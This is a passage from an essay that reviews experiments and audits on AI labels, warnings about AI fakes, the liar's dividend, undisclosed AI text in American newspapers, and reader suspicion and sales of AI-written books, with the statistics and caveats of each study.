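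The effect is clearer in studies of pictures. In April 2025 Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six images that AI had made or altered, and asked whether the events shown had happened. Two thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057, about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

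This side effect isn't necessarily harmful. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled real photographs and unlabelled AI images separately, the increase was significant for the photographs (0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1) but not for the AI images (0.011). If that difference is real, the labels mostly helped people to trust real photographs. But the two increases weren't significantly different from each other, and the researchers warn that the experiment was too small to settle whether they differ.

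Labelling does more obvious harm when people use a label about a picture to judge the claim beside it, for example by treating a real picture as proof. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey of 1,354 people, labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-generated images but increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images. CISPA, a German research institute, adds in its summary of the work that people were more likely to doubt true content when it had an AI label.

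One remedy would be to tell readers that many machine-written texts carry no label, but no published experiment seems to have tested this on people reading text. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told participants the opposite, that every AI headline would be labelled. Pennycook and colleagues instead put "Verified" tags on true stories, and MIT News reports that this eliminated the problem. When checked stories have their own tag, readers have little reason to assume that an untagged story has passed a check. A "human-made" tag could similarly give readers less reason to assume that a person wrote an untagged text, but it would not show that the tagged text is accurate, since people also write falsehoods.

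### Origin and accuracy

In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the researchers' prompt told GPT-4o to use true facts and a true quotation, with "true" in capitals each time, but GPT-4o still made errors that they had to correct. The label "AI-generated" would have fitted both the faulty drafts and the corrected messages, so readers could not have used it to tell which version they had.

A label about origin can still be a clue to accuracy if machine-written text is wrong more often than human text. Suppose 10 of every 100 articles are false, and AI wrote 60% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. If publishers label all the AI articles, 33 will carry a label, of which 6 are false and 27 true. A labelled article is then about three times as likely to be false as an unlabelled one (18% against 6%), which is a good reason to check it. But a reader who rejects every labelled article will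 be wrong about 27 of the 33. If AI wrote the same proportion of true and false articles, the label would give no information about accuracy.

Origin matters more for a photograph than for an argument, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the event. When people learn that AI made a picture of a politician's arrest, they lose their reason to think the arrest took place. An argument about drug imports is as good or bad as its facts and reasoning, whoever wrote it. This may be why labels barely changed how persuasive Gallegos's messages were, while *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found that labelling misleading AI images lowered belief in their implied claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. Origin also matters when text is testimony. A restaurant review or an eyewitness account is worth little if nobody ate the meal or saw the event, so an AI label should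 change what a reader believes.

Labels that directly address accuracy usually have a stronger effect than AI labels. Altay and Gilardi found that a "false" label worked much better than an AI label, and they recommend that platforms label false AI content as false. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in earlier work on misleading images, the label "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-generated". In their own experiment, however, "Misleading" did no better than "AI-generated", perhaps because the explanation under both labels mentioned AI.

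Lin and Zhang propose combining the two kinds of label by adding to the AI notice a warning that nobody has independently verified the information. They didn't test this, and it might only make readers doubt true posts as well as false ones. A publisher can label origin with almost no effort, because it knows whether it used AI. Somebody has to check the text before its accuracy can be labelled, and once they have found the errors, it may be more useful to correct them than to warn readers about them.

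## Experiments on whether awareness of AI fakes makes people distrust everything

An AI label applies to one text, but general warnings about AI fakes could make people distrust everything they read. Researchers have tested this by making some participants more aware of fakes than others, then measuring what participants worry about, trust, believe and read.

### A picture quiz for newspaper readers

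*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, 94% of whom were subscribers. The Munich newspaper is Germany's largest daily outside the tabloids and has about 285,000 online subscribers. It invited readers to take a short picture quiz in February and March 2025, and the researchers used the quiz to run the experiment. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper.

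About half of the readers saw three pairs of pictures and tried to say which pictures, if any, came from AI. The others saw similar pairs of real pictures and tried to say which countries they showed. Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options (left, right, both or neither). About 36% got every answer wrong, and only 2% got all three right. Readers who took the geography quiz got 88% of the answers right.

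| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in each news outlet or platform | Down about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site, first three days | Up 2.5% |
| Subscribers still subscribing after five months | Up about 1.1 percentage points |

Readers were already very worried, averaging 5.6 out of 6, and became more so. Trust fell for every source the researchers asked about: the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid Bild, X, Instagram and TikTok. The falls were tiny, although together they look like general distrust. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.019 from 2.91. Trust in X started at about 0.25 and had little room to fall, so these answers are a poor test of whether readers became more selective about their sources.

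In their 2025 abstract, Campante and colleagues reported that trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, twice the later figure, probably because they were describing a different measure. Trust in each separate source fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, but an index that averaged all the sources fell by about 0.09, because averaging removes some of the random variation between answers. They also gave the rise in retention as 1.1% in the abstract, but used percentage points in the later version. The two are nearly the same because about 96% of subscribers stayed.

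By the second week, the difference in visits between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The extra visits came almost entirely from heavy readers, who already visited the site about 11 times a day, while light readers did not visit more.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer, but it involved few people. After five months, about 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with 3% of those who took the AI quiz. In groups of about 3,000, this is a difference of roughly 35 subscribers. The trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), listed subscriptions as a main outcome but set no date for measuring them. The difference was not significant after two months and then grew steadily, so the effect looks larger at five months than it would have earlier. The quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay for a subscription.

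In February 2026 Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. The estimate was −0.017 standard deviations, and the data make an effect above about 0.1 unlikely, so one as large as the original would have been obvious. They also found no significant change in trust, but the survey was too small to detect a fall of 0.05. Because it used different people, it can't show how quickly the original participants' worry faded.

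### Why a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain why readers would trust a newspaper less but visit it more. In the model, readers want accurate information and prefer sources with less error. AI fakes add error to every source, including good newspapers, which may mistake a fake picture for a real one. If fakes added the same amount of error everywhere, good newspapers would lose part of their advantage. But a newspaper that checks pictures carefully can keep out some of the new error. Its content still becomes less reliable, but not by as much as its rivals' content.

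In the model's notation, AI adds an amount Δ to the error of an ordinary source and a smaller amount αΔ to that of a trustworthy one, where α is between 0 and 1. To see how this works, suppose that readers divide their attention between a newspaper and a social media feed in inverse proportion to their error. The newspaper starts with an error of 1 and the feed with an error of 2, and fakes add 2 to any source that does nothing about them. (These numbers and the rule for dividing attention are only for illustration.)

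| Situation | Newspaper's error | Feed's error | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Fakes affect both equally | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Newspaper keeps out three quarters of the new error | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |

In the last row, readers are right both to trust the newspaper less than before and to read it more. The newspaper gains only if it keeps out enough fakes, which in this example means stopping more than half of the new error. If it stopped only a third, its share would fall to 63%.

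The results are consistent with the model, but also with other explanations. The researchers tracked visits to the newspaper's site, so they couldn't see whether readers turned away from less reliable sources, as the model implies. Some readers may also have come back because the newspaper, which provided the quiz, seemed to be taking the problem seriously, or because they enjoyed a difficult quiz. Campante and colleagues argue that enjoyment of difficulty doesn't explain the visits, because people who found the geography quiz hard did not visit more than those who found it easy. This is weak evidence, because only about 7% of the people who took the geography quiz rated its difficulty 4 or higher on a scale up to 6, while the AI quiz averaged 4.7.

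The experiment also differs from the situation Boucher had in mind. The researchers used pictures and told readers to look for fakes, whereas someone reading an undisclosed machine-written column has no reason to ask where it came from. The experiment is therefore better evidence about open warnings than about learning from deception. The researchers also did not test whether the quiz made anyone better at recognising fakes, so all we know about what readers learned is that their concern rose.

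A second trial at the same newspaper came closer to teaching readers how to spot fakes. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups in September 2025. One group would get an emailed article with a quiz on AI-generated videos, including an explanation after each question of what to look for. Another would get an ordinary article, and the third no email. The trial registry lists the experiment as completed, but no results seem to have appeared by December 2026. Its main outcomes were browsing and subscriptions, so the results may not show whether the quiz improved readers' judgement.

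### A label and an explanation

Failing a quiz is more memorable than seeing one AI label, and the label seems to have had much less effect on people's general outlook. In the British experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, the ChatGPT label made an article seem less accurate but did not make people more concerned about misinformation in online news. Concern was 0.014 points lower on a five-point scale among people who saw the label, and the estimate makes a rise of more than about 0.07 points, less than 2% of the scale's range, unlikely. The German quiz raised concern by nearly 4% of its scale, even though concern was already so close to the top.

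The label lowered people's interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, but not their support for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that interest is an immediate reaction to a text, whereas support for a policy depends on political beliefs that one article rarely changes. People's general worries about misinformation could be just as hard to change with one article, though the researchers did not test this.

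Half the participants read an explanation of generative AI before the article, which is a more direct test of awareness. They were told that AI could produce human-like writing and realistic images, and that online news media had started to use it. This was probably new to many of them, since 53% said they had heard at most a small amount about generative AI in recent months, or weren't sure. But the explanation had no significant effect on how accurate people found the article, their interest in the policy, their support for it or their worry about misinformation.

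People can therefore learn that news organisations use AI without becoming suspicious of the news. However, the explanation was neutral and did not mention fakes or deception. It was also a single reminder, and someone who sees a hundred labels or articles about AI might react differently.

### Warnings and belief in true news

A warning about AI might make people doubt true news as well as false. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with AI, in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Others watched a video about making art with AI, which included a poem about a car made of potatoes. A third group watched nothing. Neither video gave tips for spotting fakes.

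Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether the event had really happened. Four were genuine and four were false items made with AI. People who had seen the disinformation video were nearly four percentage points more likely to call an item false, with no sign that this depended on whether the item was actually false. They became no better at telling genuine items from false ones, which participants in general could do only slightly better than chance. In their comments on the video, most said it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

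This is a fairly clear example of general distrust, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The significant result came from an analysis that treated more than 7,000 ratings as independent, although each person had given eight. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's tendency to call news false and compared the groups, the difference was not significant. The art video had almost as large an effect as the disinformation video, and the two video groups did not differ significantly. Perhaps any reminder of what AI can do makes people slightly more doubtful, or both effects may be partly chance.

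Participants who already knew about generative AI were less likely to call news false than those who didn't. Familiarity may reassure people once the initial shock has passed. But people who knew about AI in 2023 probably also differed in education and interest in the news, so this comparison is weak evidence of how more experience with AI would affect any one person.

Hoes and colleagues tested two versions of each intervention, which helps show which kinds of warning make people doubt true information. Fact-checks emphasised either the person who had made a false claim or the claim itself, tips covered either false news or political bias, and news coverage of misinformation either did or didn't explain that people rarely encounter it. The table shows how much American participants lowered their ratings on a four-point scale.

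| What participants saw | Fall for false claims | Fall for true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check about the person | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check about the claim | 0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips on false news | 0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips on biased news | Not significant | 0.10 |
| Coverage without context | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Coverage with context | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Tips on spotting bias had the worst result, because they lowered belief in true claims but not in false ones. News coverage reduced belief in true claims by the same amount whether or not it explained that misinformation was rare. Hoes and colleagues had designed the versions about bias, context and the claim itself to avoid lowering belief in true claims, but found few significant differences between the versions of each intervention. More than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in what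 they saw, so many may not have noticed how the versions differed.

Only the fact-checks improved Americans' discernment. They addressed particular claims, whereas news coverage that stresses how much misinformation exists gives people a reason to doubt claims in general. But each participant rated only three true and two false claims, so these comparisons may depend on which claims the researchers chose.

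Most of the interventions did not lower trust in institutions such as the traditional media, scientists and the government, even when they made people doubt true claims. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian found the reverse when they showed people many false headlines, which lowered trust in the news but not belief in individual headlines. Trust in claims and trust in the institutions that publish them can therefore change separately, and an experiment that measures only one can miss a change in the other. In *Author Correction* (2024), Hoes and colleagues added funding from Meta, Facebook's parent company, to their declaration of interests. Meta's platforms use some of these interventions.

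Even a small fall in belief in true claims can matter. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* argues that misinformation is so rare that reducing belief in it can only slightly improve the information people rely on, and that raising trust in reliable news would do more. Suppose that 95 of every 100 claims people meet are true, and that they react as Americans did to coverage without context. Adding up the changes in ratings, their loss of belief in true claims would be about 18 times their loss of belief in false ones. This calculation treats every claim as equally important, which is often wrong, since believing one false claim about a medicine may do more damage than doubting many true sports results.

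Teaching people to spot fakes doesn't have to make them distrust real pictures. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching 1,200 Americans to recognise AI-made pictures: written tips, visual demonstrations, a game, repeated practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI produces the images. The best method improved people's ability to tell fake pictures from real ones by 13 percentage points, without lowering their trust in real ones.

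The contrast with the Canadian experiment suggests that people need to learn how to tell real from fake, not just hear that fakes exist. But the tasks also differed. Feuerriegel and colleagues asked people to identify AI images, so signs of AI were the right evidence. Tulin and colleagues asked whether events had happened, and signs of AI would help with that only because all of their false items came from AI. Similar training in AI prose would help readers find machine-written columns, but not decide which of those columns were accurate. Training people to spot visual signs of AI may also work less well for video. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, a Swiss experiment with 1,361 people, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) found that participants struggled to identify high-quality fakes from visual features in ten-second clips.

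### The liar's dividend

General distrust can also help people who have something to hide. If any recording might be fake, a politician caught saying something shameful may escape blame by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem of inference. Suppose that voters think a share q of damaging recordings are fakes. With nothing else to go on, they should give a denial a probability of q of being true, and an alarming news report can raise q even if the number of fakes stays the same. Now suppose that they know the recording has passed a detector, which catches a share s of fakes and wrongly flags a share f of genuine recordings. The probability that the recording is fake becomes

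q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If voters think that 20% of damaging recordings are fake, then after a recording passes the check, the probability that the politician's denial is true is about 3%. If they think that half are fake, it is about 10%. Greater awareness of fakes still helps the liar, but a check that people trust removes most of the benefit. Readers can't check a written report of what a politician said in this way, because they have no recording to examine and have to rely on the reporter.

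*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether false denials work in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, some then read an invented denial in which the politician called the story false and misleading, or the video a deepfake. One version of the denial played on uncertainty about what is real, and another blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Others read no response. The table shows the average change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

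| Type of denial | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Playing on uncertainty | Up 0.17 | No significant effect in either experiment |
| Rallying supporters | Up 0.21 | No significant effect in 2021, up 0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a denial, this fell to 32–34%. Denials also increased support outside the politician's own party. The version that rallied supporters raised it by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party.

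People who saw video seem to have rejected most of the false denials, probably because it is hard to doubt that a politician said something you have just watched them say. But the denials also differed in wording, calling written stories false and videos deepfakes. A story can be false because somebody made a mistake, whereas a deepfake has to be made by somebody, which may sound less likely.

The exception in November 2022 could be an early sign that video is losing this advantage. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in that one. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, suggests that false claims may work better as awareness grows. But the November 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have been keener to defend their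 own side, and it used a different survey company. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), who ran a newer experiment with video, describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive, and one significant result out of four doesn't justify a stronger conclusion.

It is less clear that the denials work because people are aware of fakes. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the denial that played on uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians denied scandals long before anyone could generate a fake video, and the plain denial may have worked almost as well then. The researchers did not vary how much participants knew about fakes, so they could not test whether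 people who know more are easier for a liar to persuade.

The experiments had mixed results on whether people believed the denials. In most of those that measured it, a denial did not significantly reduce belief in the scandal compared with silence. In the last experiment, participants answered a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44% with silence to about 35% with a denial. Some people may support a politician who attacks a story even if they haven't decided that the story is false.

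The denials did not lower trust in the media, compared with silence, in any of the four experiments that tested this. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but an apology confirms that the reporters were right and may have raised trust. Liars may therefore benefit from general distrust without adding to it, at least when people hear only one denial. Even among people who heard no denial, only 23% to 33% said they trusted the media.

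All five experiments took place before ChatGPT was widely available, and the written scandals were ordinary news reports. A politician today could say that a chatbot invented a quotation, and many people would find that easy to believe, but the experiments can't show whether it would work better than the older excuse. They may also exaggerate how much a denial helps the politician, because participants read it straight after the scandal. In one experiment, some participants then read a fact-check that rejected the denial, and the politician's gain disappeared. Without the fact-check, the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline statistical significance.

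Outside experiments, people may dismiss a recording without thinking about AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined responses to a voice recording that an Israeli news presenter posted on Twitter in March 2024. In it, Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, appeared to order attacks on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports concluded that AI had generated it. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. People rejected the story mainly because it conflicted with their political views. Some accepted the recording as real but explained it in a way that suited their views. Those who rejected it happened to be right, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording.

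## Undisclosed machine text in newspapers and books

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the machine-written texts, and some corrected them before participants read them. We can't learn from those experiments how accurate machine text is when publishers use it without telling readers, so someone has to examine published newspapers and books.

### AI text in American newspapers

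Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran the articles through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, about 9% in total. Mixed means that some passages looked AI-written and others human. An article could get this label whether the reporter asked a chatbot to polish a few paragraphs or to write half the story.

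Some readers will see far more of this text than others. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a print circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. A minority of the smaller papers published most of their group's flagged articles, since half of them had fewer than 3% of their articles flagged. AI text was most common in articles about weather, science and technology, and health. One outlet seemed to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters.

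Newspapers rarely disclosed the use of AI in the flagged articles. Russell and colleagues report five disclosures in 100 flagged articles in their abstract. In the full paper, they report seven in a larger check of 200 articles, each from a different newspaper. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI and two banned its use. If Pangram was right about the articles in those two papers, a ban doesn't guarantee that editors know when they are publishing AI text.

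Russell and colleagues also tested 44,803 opinion pieces published since August 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. They compared opinion pieces with news articles published in the same papers in the summer of 2025.

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
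| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10.1 |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% | 6.8 |
| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% | 6.4 |

The overall figure of 6.4 covers a wide range, and the difference at the New York Times was modest. Most writers of flagged pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed. The typical case is therefore a well-known guest's article with some AI passages, and the guest's fame gives readers little reason to be suspicious.

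### How far to trust the detector

All these figures depend on Pangram, and the company that makes it has an interest in them. Four of the paper's eight authors worked there, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. One of them, Bradley Emi, co-founded the company.

Pangram is a neural network trained on large numbers of human and AI texts. It splits an article into segments, estimates how likely each is to be AI-written, and combines the estimates into a label for the whole. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) explains that to avoid accusing human writers, the company's engineers search for human texts that the program mistakes for AI, generate similar texts with a language model, and train the program on both. The training also penalises labelling a human text as AI more heavily than missing an AI text. Emi warns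 that the program is less reliable on very short or formulaic writing and advises against using it on templates. Weather reports often follow a template, so their high score may be less reliable, although one of the large newspaper owners discloses that it uses AI for them.

Emi reports that Pangram wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, or one in 100,000. Tests by others have found higher but still low rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which declares no conflict of interest, found a rate of 0.08% on news written before 2020. In the same study, Pangram missed no more than 0.33% of the news articles generated with four AI models. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.10%, which is a hundred times the company's figure for news.

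Even a false-positive rate of 0.10% would account for only about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the main audit. False positives matter more in the news pages of the three national papers, where Pangram flagged so few articles that about one flag in seven could be false. But a uniform false-positive rate can't explain why opinion pieces contain more AI text than news, because subtracting 0.10 percentage points from both rates would raise the ratio between them from 6.4 to about 7.

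A more serious worry is that these tests used only text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, whereas newspapers publish a lot that mixes the two. GPTZero, a rival detector, matched Pangram's label on 490 of 500 articles Pangram had labelled human, but on only 392 of 500 it had labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the two programs probably treat mixed text differently. If GPTZero were right about all the disputed articles, the share of AI-generated articles would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%, still thousands of articles in one summer.

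Pangram could also be missing some AI text. The research organisation Epoch AI tested a newer version in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. It detected every passage that a model had written from a simple request and wrongly flagged none of the 495 human ones. When a model imitated an author's style from five samples, Pangram missed 10% of the passages. Writers who disguise their use of AI are therefore more likely to escape an audit like this one.

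### Errors in AI-generated articles

Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written for hallucinations, which are fluent claims that are false or have no basis in the source. They found at least one hallucination in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the human-written ones, which gives their ratio of 8.2.

Some of the errors would be hard for an ordinary reader to catch. One article said that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, when the true figure is 19%. Another quoted remarks from a public meeting that do not appear in the transcript. Local readers had a better chance of catching the error in an article about their newspaper's history, which said the paper came out in print five days a week instead of two.

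The comparison controls for very little. Russell and colleagues do not describe matching the two sets of articles by topic, newspaper or author. AI-generated articles came disproportionately from smaller papers, and a newsroom without enough staff to write its own stories may also lack the staff to check them, so weak editing could explain some of the gap. They also don't report hiding Pangram's labels from whoever checked the facts, and a checker who knows that an article is AI-generated may look harder for mistakes. The ratio is also imprecise because the human group had only five faulty articles. By a standard calculation, the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 3 to 20.

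Still, a gap of 36 percentage points is too large to put down to chance, and only a great deal of bad editing or biased checking could explain all of it. An editor deciding whether to use AI needs to know if it caused the errors, but a reader deciding how far to trust an article only needs to know that articles of this kind are wrong more often.

If both samples are typical of the papers in the audit, about 52 of every 1,000 articles would be AI-generated, and 21 of those would contain a false claim. Another 909 would be human-written, and 45 of those would contain one. The remaining 40 or so would be mixed articles, which nobody checked. AI-generated articles would make up about one in twenty of all articles but nearly a third of the faulty ones. This is good support for the view that unlabelled machine text spreads unreliable content.

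The same figures also suggest that readers should not become much more distrustful of newspapers in general. Excluding mixed articles, about 93% of articles have no detected error, and the share would be 95% if people had written them all. Readers should doubt the AI-generated articles in particular, but they can't easily do this because almost none are labelled and laboratory experiments have found that most people can't recognise them. Readers whose local paper relies heavily on AI would, however, have good reason to trust that paper less.

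None of this evidence shows how accurate AI-assisted opinion pieces are. Russell and colleagues fact-checked only their collection of recent news and left out mixed articles, which make up most of the flagged opinion pieces. A senator who asks a chatbot to tidy a draft may introduce no errors.

### Readers who suspect a book

Unlike newspaper audits, Amazon reviews record what readers thought. Reviewers aren't asked about AI, so an accusation is a sign that a reader became suspicious unprompted. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. Dibia then scored 50 reviews by hand without seeing the model's scores, and agreed with it in 49 cases about whether the reviewer suspected AI.

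Only 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, expressed suspicion. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in the seven other categories. The 35.1% comes from 13 reviews of three books, so it reflects those books more than the whole category. Two of the 38 reviews were not accusations of AI use. One, from 2018, probably meant that a human ghostwriter had written the book.

The table shows the main evidence that reviewers gave in the other 36.

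| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No evidence | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as strange pictures | 4 |
| An author who doesn't seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Many of these reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or repetitive writing. Two accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. All six accusations in the computer security category concerned guides to certification exams, which tend to be formulaic because they follow a published list of exam topics. Some reviewers also took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the expert readers whom Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested took perfect grammar as one.

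Other accusations had better support. At least two reviewers suspected each of eight books, and for four of these the reviewers also cited specific evidence. One reviewer of a gardening guide wrote that its author did not exist, its information was incorrect and its photographs showed the wrong plants. Dibia regards specific evidence from several reviewers as a much stronger signal than a lone complaint. That seems right, although Amazon reviewers can read one another's reviews before writing their own, so their suspicions may not be independent. Dibia did not establish whether AI had written any of the books.

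A book's subject also affects whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also suspected AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI text, but a reader who has just read about ChatGPT is also more likely to think of it as an explanation for dull prose.

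Reviewers who suspected machine authorship rarely relied on facts, which counts more than any other result against the argument that exposure makes readers more discerning. They complained about errors more often than other critical reviewers did, but only two of the 36 reviews gave errors as the main evidence. Most of these reviewers had noticed that a book was boring or badly written, which would not help them spot a well-written falsehood.

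A book can keep a good rating even when critical reviewers suspect that AI wrote it. Dibia collected 18 critical reviews of *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide to making money with AI, and half of the reviewers suspected AI authorship. The book still averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews. Dibia's sample was small and deliberately critical, so it doesn't show that half of all readers were suspicious. Many buyers may not have noticed signs of AI writing, and others may not have minded it in a book about using AI.

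Books that drew suspicion also ranked no lower on Amazon's bestseller lists than the others. However, Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so any book whose sales were ruined by suspicion would have been left out.

### Sales of AI-written novels

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by including books that sold poorly. The researchers took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out only those with almost no sales activity. None came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram and matched the results to daily sales on Amazon. The table covers any advance orders and the first 90 days after release.

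| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of novels | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a novel with more than 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. Suspicion might have put some buyers off, but these novels' share of the sample's sales still rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000.

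Differences between authors seem to explain most of the weaker average sales of books with AI text. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 Amazon ebooks through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Books with AI text had an average of 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the rest, and an average score of 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46. But the writers who adopted AI were mostly inexperienced or already less popular. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap in readership remained. Reader suspicion could account for some of that remaining gap, but so could weaker writing or less effort spent promoting a book that was quick to produce.

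The readership gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. If readers had been learning to recognise and avoid AI books, we would expect the gap to widen, unless the books were improving faster than readers' ability to spot them. That may well have happened, since the models got better and more capable authors began to use them. The trend is therefore not evidence that readers were learning, though it doesn't rule that out.

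Detection errors make the sales comparison less certain. Dibia cites an experiment in which leading detectors caught 97% of the literary prose a model wrote from a direct request, but only 3% of what it wrote after further training on a particular author's books. If commercially successful authors use such methods, some of the best-selling AI novels are counted among those with no detected AI text, and AI novels sell better than the table suggests.

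Human authors also seem to have lost income. In seven of the eight genres that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, novels with no detected AI text earned less in their first 90 days if published in 2025 than in 2023. General distrust might explain this, if buyers who can't tell which novels are AI-written have become warier of every unknown author. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the explanation that more novels were competing for the same readers. In the eighth genre, fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, earnings rose by 35%.

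Both explanations predict lower earnings for human authors, so the sales figures can't distinguish between them. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books and their readership stayed stable, which is hard to reconcile with a broad loss of trust. But their sample covered all kinds of ebooks, so a loss of trust confined to self-published novels might not show up in it.

We also can't tell from these sales what a label would have done. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that hiding AI use might help a novel sell, if informed readers would be less inclined to buy it, but they had no labelled novels to compare. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content but does not tell buyers. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass quotes a customer's review of a book by a man who has put 445 ChatGPT-written titles on sale. The reviewer blamed Amazon for "allowing people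 to sell AI slop without at least informing its customers".

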